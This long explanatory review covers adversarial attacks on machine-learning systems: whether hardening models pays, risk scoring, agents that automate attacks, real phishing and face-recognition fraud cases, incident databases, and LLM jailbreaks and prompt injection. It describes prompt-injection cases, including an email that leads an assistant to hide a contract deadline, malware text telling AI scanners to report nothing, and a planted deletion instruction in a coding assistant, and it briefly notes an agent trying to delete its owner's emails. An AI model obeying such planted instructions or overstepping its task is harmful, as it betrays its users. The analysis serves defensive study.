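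Goodfellow illustrated the idea with three image classifiers from a study he wrote with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin. One used adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also trains the model to produce similar outputs for an image and its altered version. This classifier was a better choice than an undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested.

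A model with a more conventional form of adversarial training was never the best of the three, although it was more accurate than the logit-pairing model on clean images and more robust than the undefended one. In the example above, a third model with 74% clean accuracy and 15% attacked accuracy would also never be the best. It would beat the ordinary model only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks, and at those rates the hardened model is better than both.

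The 7.1% figure depended on an attack that took only ten steps. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye later ran a much longer attack on the logit-pairing defence, and the defended model's accuracy fell almost to zero. In the example, if a stronger attack cut the hardened model's attacked accuracy from 40% to 6%, G would fall to 2 and the break-even share would rise from 10% to 67%.

### The case against hardening most models

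Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper first released in 2023, use a similar calculation to argue that most companies shouldn't build hardened models yet. Write A for the ordinary model's accuracy, z for the accuracy lost by hardening and p for the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the hardened one, which still makes its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, hardening breaks even when

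A × p = z

For a model with 95% accuracy facing attacks on 1% of its inputs, the hardened version must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate. This follows from the earlier formula when accuracy on attacked inputs is zero for the ordinary model and A − z for the hardened one.

Hardening also costs money, since adversarial training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Let D be the extra cost per prediction, A the accuracy before hardening, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. Hardening pays only if an error costs at least D / (Ap − z). Suppose hardening costs $90,000, spread over 10 million predictions, and lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. If 2% of inputs are attacks, the threshold is $0.009 / (0.019 − 0.01), or $1 per error. If only 1% are, Ap − z is negative, and hardening doesn't pay however much an error costs.

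The assumptions about which attacks succeed favour hardening, which strengthens the argument, but the assumption that all errors cost the same weakens it. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a loan. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad, so lending to the fraudster can be orders of magnitude more expensive.

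They then sort attacks on a typical company by type and by how much the attacker knows:

| Attack | Little or some knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its data | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

Some researchers call attacks that require full knowledge of the target system impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

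These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The poisoning rating is hard to accept for models trained on web data, because Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that someone could cheaply buy control of part of a large image dataset.

Raff and colleagues recommend trying cheaper protections first. A company can sign each training example and its label cryptographically, which reveals any later change to either. It can require users to register before they query a model, and retrain the model often enough that attacks go out of date. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate p. If they check 1,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%, provided the checkers would recognise an attack.

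### Eight cases and some exceptions

To test the argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public collection run by the non-profit MITRE. In most of the eight, they thought an easier attack existed, the attacker's goal made little sense, or ordinary security measures would have been enough.

One attack copied a translation service for a single pair of languages by sending it sentences and training a new model on the translations. Copying every pair would take more than 5,000 such attacks. A patterned sticker on a hat stopped a face recognition system from identifying the wearer, but such a conspicuous sticker would attract attention. An attack on speaker recognition seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. Researchers evaded a commercial spam filter by building a copy of it, but other parts of the email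 security system still worked. The least relevant case, in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, didn't involve attacking a model.

Two cases did call for hardened models. The antivirus product Cylance contained a list of harmless programs, and adding text taken from it to malware made the malware look safe, much as adding harmless words helps spam get past a filter. Anyone could get the product and study it, so its makers couldn't rely on restricting access. In the other case, a face recognition company had exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. A hardened model would have helped, but only as a second line of defence after basic security had failed.

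In the remaining case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues say that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been safer than hardening the model. That may be right, but the case also shows that fooling a deployed model can be very profitable.

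We can't tell from the review how common such attacks are. Several of its cases were demonstrations by researchers, and Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, which may be the cheapest kind. No one tested whether the suggested remedies would have worked. Some of the objections depend on what the attacker wants, since a company that needs only one language pair has no reason to copy the other 5,000.

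The paper makes exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer large rewards, and for companies whose models many other businesses build into their products. It advises them to list plausible attacks on each model, harden the models most at risk and reduce the remaining risk by other means. It also says that every company should plan to harden its models in the long term, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as ordinary security improves.

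### Scoring the risks

A company that wants to follow this advice has to decide which attacks matter most. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) describe FRAME, a largely automated way to rank them. The owner of the machine-learning system first chooses a possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that person could do and how much harm different failures would cause. FRAME then gives each attack on a fixed list a score from 0 to 10.

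To estimate feasibility, it multiplies ratings between 0 and 1 for each thing the attack requires, such as the ability to alter training data. It takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. A success rate comes from published papers on similar attacks and systems. Then

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

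FRAME calculates separate likelihoods for the digital and physical versions of an attack, then combines them into the chance that at least one succeeds. The impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, although the printed formula would make it fall, apparently because of a mistake.

Suppose a digital attack has three requirements rated 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. If the products for all the attacks range from 0.01 to 1, the rescaled feasibility is 0.65. With a success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.8, the risk score is 3.1. If the least feasible attack had a product of 0.001 instead, the digital attack's score would rise to 3.7, although nothing about the digital attack had changed. The scores are therefore better for ranking attacks on one system than for estimating how likely they are.

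In one test, Shapira and colleagues scored the risks that someone posing as a buyer poses to a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping website. The top risk, with a score of 6.0, was that this person would post many versions of a review and watch which ones rose in the ranking. Adversarial training reduced the estimated score to 1.8, which is the old score multiplied by the attack's 30% success rate against retrained models. But the old score already included a success rate, so this calculation counts success twice and probably exaggerates the benefit.

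The published success rates are a bigger problem. A language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Even when the extraction is correct, laboratory results can differ greatly from results in practice, as the tests on production cars showed. FRAME also measures harm to the system's owner but not profit to the attacker, so an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out can still score highly.

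Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems used by organisations. People who worked on each system agreed that FRAME's top five attacks were the most serious, and three experts in adversarial machine learning rated the rankings' accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. However, the experts saw FRAME's output before judging it and worked as a group. Their approval shows that the rankings seem reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they predict anything.

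In a better test, several experts would rank the attacks independently, without seeing FRAME's answer, and the testers would check whether FRAME agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another. The test should also compare FRAME with a simple rule such as "put evasion first", because evasion came near the top for almost every system. Testers could then try the attacks and record how much time and money each success took. The hardest test would be to record FRAME's scores for many systems and wait to see which attacks occur, but this could take years because so few incidents are reported.

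### When costs fall

The main objection to these calculations is that costs fall and attackers adapt, so an attack that isn't worthwhile today may become so before a company has time to harden its model. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, are one reason to expect this.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers. The agent received a defence's code and had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within a small norm budget. It succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half. The best agent broke 11 of 51 defences (21%) in their original research code. A different agent broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

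Much of the agents' difficulty was with untidy software rather than the idea of the attack. They often failed to get the code running in a usable form or to obtain a gradient from it, and none broke any of the 16 defences that used one outdated software library. Model fees were between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, an agent that succeeded 21% of the time would cost less than $18 per success, excluding computing time. The agents used models from early 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since.

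More recent agents have also improved the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised algorithms for attacking language models. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, including on a model that its developers had hardened and that the agents hadn't used while developing the attack. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier work. The attacks also require full access to the target model, so automation has done more to reduce the expertise needed to design an attack than to solve the problem of access.

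Cheaper attacks can also make less valuable targets worth attacking. If the phisher's optimised page costs $60 and has a 0.9 chance of success, it is profitable only if a success is worth more than about $67. If the page costs $10, the threshold falls to about $11. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this argument about cyberattacks in general. It suggests that agents can try many systems at once and profit from ones that attackers used to ignore, even if most attempts fail. This is a prediction about incentives. Automation will also make simple attacks cheaper and help defenders find weaknesses first.

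Falling costs affect the break-even calculation because the share of attacked inputs can change. Suppose attackers alter 2% of the inputs to the ordinary model, which has 76% clean accuracy. The model is then right about 74.6% of the time, and hardening it looks like a mistake. Then a cheap tool raises the share to 15%, and the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 65.2%. The company switches to the hardened model, most of the attackers give up, and the share returns to 2%. The hardened model is now right about 71.4% of the time. Someone who looked only at the current 2% would conclude that the ordinary model is better and switch back, and the attackers would return.

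## What attackers of deployed systems have been found to do

A company deciding whether a model is worth hardening has to estimate how many of the model's inputs are attacks. Published cases could help, but researchers carried out many of the attacks that papers call "real-world".

### Four grades of evidence

Raff and colleagues count a case as real only if the target didn't want it to happen and the attacker meant harm. Even then, an attempt may fail, so it helps to separate four grades of evidence:

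| Grade | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers fool a model or system that they control | The attack can work |
| Test on a live product | Researchers fool a product in use, without meaning harm | The attack can get past the rest of the system too |
| Malicious attempt | Someone with something to gain tries the attack | Someone thought it worth trying |
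| Harmful success | The attempt works and someone suffers for it | The attack can pay off in practice |

Nasr and colleagues tested a live product by sending themselves a malicious PDF through Gmail. The test proved that the weakness was real, but not that any criminal had used it.

MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The top level therefore includes both failed attempts and harmful successes. A single incident is enough to reach it, so the rating doesn't indicate how common a technique is.

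A phisher can make an adversarial example by blurring a logo by hand or by having a program calculate which pixels to change. Only the second method would show that criminals use the techniques most papers study.

### A month of uncertain phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a security company's phishing detector. The detector scores each page using several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare pages visually and detect login forms. The company's analysts check pages with inconclusive scores.

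In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The search covered the 40 website domains that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

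They then counted the tricks in the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
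| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Several of the tricks stop software from reading the name of the company being imitated, much as spammers distorted the text in their images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers probably hadn't used gradients. Querying the detector would also have been slow, because a phisher would have had to subscribe to the security company's product, open the phishing page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

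About 2.2% of the inspected pages looked adversarial. If the uninspected half of the uncertain pages were similar, there would have been about 200 such pages that month. These figures don't measure the share of all phishing pages that used evasion, because the study covers only pages from one company that the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have given a confident "harmless" score to a page that fooled it completely, so the analysts would never have seen it, and it would have blocked a clumsy attempt outright.

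The inspection was also better at finding some attacks than others. A person looking at a screenshot can see a blurred logo but could easily miss the kind of faint pattern a gradient attack produces. Nobody can prove from a finished page how its author made it, and Apruzzese and colleagues remark that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

It is unclear how much harm these pages did. A later paper describes the 9,174 pages as false negatives, meaning phishing that the detector missed, but the original study says only that the detector gave uncertain results for them. The ATLAS record of the case, which the website PromptRiskDB republishes as *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, states that the pages evaded the visual model but that other parts of the system identified them. The study is therefore good evidence of malicious attempts but weak evidence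 that they caused harm.

### Whether evasive pages still fool people

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested how well 470 people in the United States could recognize phishing pages. Each person saw screenshots of 15 pages, seven of them legitimate, and judged whether each was phishing. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the others saw evasive ones, including some of the 100 pages from the July 2022 study.

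Yuan and colleagues also made four kinds of evasive page themselves, by altering phishing pages until their own detector missed them.

| Phishing page | Share of viewers who recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, from real phishers | 63% |
| Evasive, with added typing errors | 85% |
| Evasive, with added footer images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |

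The size of a change was a poor guide to whether people noticed it. Yuan and colleagues analysed 93 comments on the pages with typing errors, and 69 of them mentioned the errors. Only 3 of 89 comments on the pages with a new background mentioned the background.

An ordinary phishing page fooled 49% of viewers, and a real evasive page fooled 37%. Evasion therefore helps the phisher only if it makes the page at least 1.3 times as likely to get past the detector (0.49/0.37). Pages with typing errors fooled only 15% of viewers, so for them the factor is about 3.3. A laboratory evaluation that measures only the detector's errors would miss this drop in viewers fooled.

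However, the real evasive pages may have been easier to spot for other reasons. They imitated only eight of the 15 brands, and they came from different phishers and a newer collection than the ordinary pages. Yuan and colleagues had told participants to look for phishing, so people would probably do worse in everyday life. Participants were more often wrong about brands whose websites they visited regularly, perhaps because they were overconfident.

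*From ML to LLM*, a later laboratory study, combines the same two tests. It describes a tool that adds phishing features to legitimate pages, which significantly lowered the detection rates of three specialised detectors. A detector built on a language model that also reads images did better but still made mistakes. Many of the pages also deceived people.

### Fraud against face recognition

The clearest examples of successful, harmful attacks involve facial recognition systems. Raff and colleagues' list of supposedly real cases included criminals who got past a Chinese government system to issue false tax invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they used an app to turn illegally obtained photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. They then took over a phone's camera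 so the system received the video instead of a live picture.

The amount they gained is less clear. According to the ATLAS record, as republished by PromptRiskDB, the pair collected $77 million. But the South China Morning Post, citing Shanghai prosecutors, gives 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the value of the invoices. Sellers of false invoices don't necessarily receive the face value, so the pair may have earned much less.

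Other people could buy the means to do the same. In the conference talk *The Living Dead*, Wang (2023) listed black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $300 for software and lessons in animating them, and $250 for a modified device. Wang also described two men who opened 76 fake accounts at a bank in 2019 by fooling its face recognition. At the listed prices, 76 accounts would have cost $930 in equipment and photographs, or about $12 each.

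OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), an automatically generated summary of news reports, describes local government employees in Wenzhou who needed only to hold up printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Like Gilmer and colleagues' phone thief, these attackers only had to fool a machine, so they had no reason to keep their changes small. In the tax fraud, the system may even have matched the face to the right person, but it wrongly accepted that this person was in front of the camera.

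### What the incident databases contain

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The counts are low partly because of the search terms, since a journalist writing about people using masks to fool a time clock might use neither.

Two years earlier, the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The database contained no evidence of a share close to that.

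The database has since grown, and its numbering had reached incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The 2022 total is a similar figure, but it counted reports, and one incident can have several.

Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, Atherton put 11 in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The group includes attacks on models, but also criminals' use of AI as a tool and an agent that mistakenly tried to delete its owner's emails. In one case, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions in a malicious attempt to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In another, a user's attack reportedly succeeded and caused harm when a message in Morse code made a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

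Such counts do not establish a trend. For the previous three months, the AI Incident Database (2026) put five incidents under cybersecurity and adversarial use and seven in a separate but overlapping group for agents. The apparent rise from five to 11 could come entirely from merging the two groups. Atherton also warns that the groups don't measure how often harms occur, because they depend on what the editors looked into. One large cluster of incidents in Kosovo came from a deliberate search through older local news.

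The choice of method affects the total even more. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers incidents and hazards from news articles, listed about 19,565 in December 2026, roughly 12 times as many as the database. Neither total shows how many inputs the affected systems handled, so a company cannot use either to work out the share of attacked inputs it needs for its break-even calculation.

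### Sorting the ATLAS cases

ATLAS covers a narrower subject in more detail. It had 33 case studies in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported that a joint project with companies had contributed more than 20 new ones, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. These ATLAS cases illustrate the four grades:

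| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap attack on identity checks | Testers passed a check under a false identity in a test environment | Laboratory demonstration |
| Microsoft Azure service | Testers prepared inputs using the target's model and data, then fooled the live system | Test on a live product |
| Phishing pages of July 2022 | Phishers evaded a visual model, but other components caught the pages | Malicious attempt |
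| Skynet malware | A malware author included a message telling AI scanners to report no malware, but it didn't work on the models researchers tried | Malicious attempt |
| Chinese tax fraud | Criminals passed a face check and issued false invoices | Harmful success |

The face-swap case is on the border between two grades. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the testers worked for iProov, a biometrics company, and used widely available software. Their method closely resembled the one used in the tax fraud, so the test was realistic even though no customer was at risk.

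The attack on the Azure service is the closest of the five to academic research. According to PromptRiskDB, the testers optimised their inputs offline with full knowledge of the model, then checked that the inputs worked on the production system. This shows that such attacks can succeed outside the laboratory, but the testers already had the target's model and data.

MITRE labels each case as an "incident" or an "exercise". In the July 2026 edition, MITRE (2026) labels eight of the 13 cases numbered 42 to 54 as exercises, most of them researchers' demonstrations against AI agents. The other five are incidents, but none is a harmful success achieved by fooling a model:

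- In two, spies used a language model or its online service to help run their malware. The model was a tool and not the target.
- One was Skynet, which appeared to be an unfinished prototype.
- In another, someone slipped instructions to delete users' files into an update of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon distributed the update, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.
- In the last, someone published a fake copy of an email company's connector for AI agents. Once it was popular, they changed it to send them a copy of every email. This did real harm, but it was ordinary malicious software and didn't need to deceive a model.

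Thirteen consecutive cases aren't a representative sample of ATLAS, let alone of all attacks. But they show why the number of "incidents" in a catalogue can't be used as a count of successful attacks on models.

There are also recorded cases of poisoning. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites attackers who poisoned the malware-detection service VirusTotal so that it classified harmless files as malware. It also cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours of Tay's release, users had taught it to post abusive messages just by talking to it.

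### What practitioners have said

Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly asked people who build machine learning systems about such attacks, and have mostly found them poorly prepared. Kumar and others interviewed people at 28 organisations in 2020. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models, and their main worry was poisoning. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to building hardened models.

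In 2021, Boenisch and others found that many developers had never thought about securing their models. A year later, Bieringer and others reported that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about adversarial machine learning, though most didn't understand it well enough to protect their systems. When Grosse and others asked practitioners about defences in 2022, the general response was "Why do so?" One reason may be that many projects gave outsiders little or no access, as Grosse and others found in a 2023 survey.

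Mink and colleagues conducted 21 interviews with data scientists and engineers to find out why companies rarely defend their machine learning models against attacks. Almost none of the interviewees had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards. Their training and projects almost never covered such attacks, and several regarded machine learning and security as separate fields. In many companies it was unclear whether the machine learning team or the security team was responsible for protecting a model. Interviewees who wanted defences had trouble finding any that were ready for production use.

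Many of the 21 interview participants worked on tasks such as sales forecasting, property valuation and logistics, often with data from inside a company. Few outsiders could send inputs to these models or profit from their errors. A sales forecaster who doesn't know what an adversarial example is may still be right not to worry about one. The interviews are much more troubling in the case of participants whose models served banks or the military.

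More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks was statistically linked to education and work experience in security, but not in machine learning.

With 12 people, that contrast is weak. The p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, was 0.035 for work in security and 0.056 for work in machine learning. These values are nearly the same, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, so that comparison depends on the other two. The survey also can't show whether attitudes have changed since AI agents came into wide use.

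### Good priorities or missing detection

Practitioners may show little concern because they have judged their priorities correctly. Attackers have easier methods, as the phishing study suggests. Raff and colleagues note that malware authors can evade current antivirus products with off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents, and so don't need adversarial machine learning. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos similarly argued in the online discussion of 2022 that many attacks that were more common already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?"

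The other explanation is that attacks happen but practitioners don't notice them. Mink and colleagues think public reports may understate the number of attacks, because they are hard to detect and companies have only recently begun to audit their models.

How much an absence of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a report would be if attacks were happening. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are targeting a certain model, and then hears of no attacks. If monitoring would have revealed attacks 90% of the time, the probability falls to

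0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If monitoring would have revealed them only 5% of the time, the same silence lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%.

Suppose victims notice half of all successful attacks, someone correctly identifies a fifth of those as attacks on the model, and a tenth of the identified cases become public. Only 1% of successful attacks would then appear in a database, and after 100 successful attacks there would still be a 37% chance (0.99^100) of no public reports.

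A lack of reported attacks is more informative where harm is easy to see and people have looked for it. Spam that gets past a filter lands in someone's inbox, and victims of phishing often discover that money is missing. Security companies also employ analysts to study what their detectors missed. If large numbers of phishers were using gradient attacks, their tools would probably have turned up on seized computers or for sale, as the kits for fooling face checks did. The lack of such evidence is a fairly good reason to think these methods are uncommon in mass phishing.

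The same reasoning is weak for a backdoor planted in training data, which has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. It is also weak for rare attacks on valuable targets, because a careful attacker would avoid repeating a method and the victim might prefer not to report the attack.

The two explanations can both be right, for different companies. Firms such as Sophos and Facebook study attacks every day, so there is some reason to trust their view that simpler methods matter more. The practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had no monitoring, so their lack of concern is not evidence that their models were safe. Companies would learn more from the random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend, because these would include inputs that the model confidently accepts. The phishing study left out those inputs, which would include the most successful attacks.

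## Language models: real attackers without agreed limits

People who get a chatbot to break its rules often post the result on social media, while people who attack phishing detectors rarely publicize it. Researchers who study language models therefore don't have to invent an attacker, but they have had more trouble agreeing on what the attacker may do and what counts as success.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

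A jailbreak is an attack by the model's user, such as someone who wants bomb-making instructions. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that makes the model act against its user.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The model's user | Anyone who can put text where the model will read it |
| Aim | Output that the developer forbids | An action that the user doesn't want |
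| Possible gain | Dangerous information, abusive text, or the fun of succeeding | Private data, money or sabotage |
| Who is harmed | Mostly other people | Mostly the user |
| Need to hide the attack | Little or none | Usually strong |

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, call the two attackers a malicious user and a malicious third party.

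*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second. A user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. One message that looks like marketing contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

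The attack works because the user's request and the emails reach the model as text in the same input. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". An agent with access to emails or passwords could leak them to the attacker.

### No original to stay close to

The standard rules limit how far an attacker may change an image because the correct label depends on the image. Someone who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A model should never give out certain information, whatever the input, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve an original. A jailbreaker can use any input, just as the phone thief can hold anything up to the camera.

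Someone who plants instructions in an email has more reason for restraint, but needs to hide the attack only from the user. The user often sees only the assistant's final answer, so the planted text can be long and blatant. Dziemian and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the final answer gave no sign of it. This condition is meant to keep the attack unnoticed, as ε was for images, but it applies to the output instead of the input.

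If every input is allowed, a user can get harmful text from a model by asking it to repeat a passage the user has just typed, and few people would call that a new vulnerability. Rando and colleagues add that some attackers can change the model, by training it further or deleting parts of it. Doing this to an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers, but a retrained language model that reveals dangerous information is useful to the attacker.

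### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial research on language models has become harder in all three respects, and warn that another decade of work may produce little progress. They examine six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning.

Successful attacks on language models are hard to define, partly because "harmful" is ambiguous. An image classifier is wrong if its answer differs from the label, but people disagree about whether a vague description of a weapon is harmful, and non-experts can't tell whether instructions for making one would work.

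Finding an attack by optimisation is harder for text than for images because text comes in separate units. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and see the score rise, but can't move a word slightly towards another word. Researchers also have no formula for harm that a program could maximise, so they often use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to help, which is also difficult to optimise. Defenders can't easily prove anything about a set of attacks that has no defined limits.

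Evaluation usually depends on a second language model that judges the answers. Suppose 100 attacks produce 40 answers that aren't refusals, and only 10 of those contain usable harmful information. If the judge counts every non-refusal as a success, the measured success rate is 40% instead of 10%. A judge can also undercount. If it recognises only seven of the 10 harmful answers, and a defence's filter blocks those seven but misses the same three, the study will report no successful attacks even though three succeeded.

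A defence can also score perfectly by refusing everything, so researchers have to measure how useful the model remains. Many important models are closed and change without notice, and even a single version can behave differently in different products. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its website, where the model receives extra safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them.

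The success of a prompt injection is easier to judge, since a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent a forbidden email. The difficulty is building a realistic set of tools, files and messages for the agent to work with.

### Two reasons, and a request to name them

Rando and colleagues accept at least two reasons for research on attacks: finding real security vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They want researchers to state which of these purposes each paper serves, and readers to judge the paper by that purpose.

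A security paper can be valuable even if its problem is vague, provided the possible harm is clear and immediate. For example, showing that people can make a popular chatbot produce dangerous material is useful even if no one can measure "dangerous" exactly. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the small-perturbation problem in vision. They write that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader ones.

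They also set out the main objection to their position, which is that the field has at last taken up the real problem. On this view, small perturbations were always a stand-in for that problem. Researchers could have invented a similar exercise for text, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they chose to study attackers who can write anything. The work looks harder because it represents the problem more honestly.

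This objection is strong, because Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to study unrestricted attackers. Spam research also managed without a perturbation limit (ε), because spam must sell something. Prompt injection has a similar constraint, since the planted text must make an agent do a particular thing. The constraint is weaker for jailbreaks, because people don't agree on which outputs would do harm. The objection is therefore stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, although a problem can be realistic without anyone measuring it well.

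Others say that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than give the right answer in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.

They also consider the view that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce failures enough, even if the model itself stays vulnerable. They agree that such layers protect users, but worry that complicated, secret systems prevent independent testing. Some people say that newer models are already harder to attack, and they reply that average behaviour has improved much more than worst-case behaviour.

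### Worst cases and likely users

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues' 2023 study is an example of the scientific kind. They said they were mostly "not concerned with any particular practical adversary" and accepted any input that made a model produce abusive text. One motive was the possibility that a future model could do great damage if it misbehaved even once.

They first tried two existing programs that search for harmful text inputs. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid abusive output, the better program succeeded at most 8% of the time, even when it could add 30 tokens. This could mean that the model was robust or that the programs were weak.

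To find out which, they built tests that were guaranteed to have a solution. They took phrases that GPT-2, a small model, almost always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They then tried huge numbers of short preceding texts until one made the model produce a rare continuation. The search programs had to find any text with the same effect.

| Search method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
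|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The programs missed most of the solutions, so their failure against Vicuna was not evidence that the model was safe. The researchers then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient-based attacks work well on images, and the altered images made the models produce the chosen abusive output every time.

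Other researchers start from what users do. *AutoRISE* (2026) mentions WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak tactics people have already used. Such a collection is a better guide than a worst-case search to the attacks a chatbot will soon face, but it leaves out anything nobody has tried. A worst-case search can find strings of gibberish that no user would type.

The two approaches can produce very different results for the same model. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a known tactic and the tactic works 5% of the time, a million conversations include about five successful jailbreaks. A search with full access might break the same model on every request. The first figure helps a company estimate its present losses, and the second is more relevant if a single failure would be a disaster.

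### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue for narrow problems. They think current studies mix the question of what a model should refuse with the question of how firmly it keeps to its training under attack. Some benchmarks, for example, count copying protected text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it.

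One remedy is to test a single, easily recognised behaviour, such as whether the model uses slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a hidden phrase. It is then clear whether an attack has succeeded, and researchers know in advance that a solution exists. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to prioritise working with open models and shared test software over breaking the newest commercial system.
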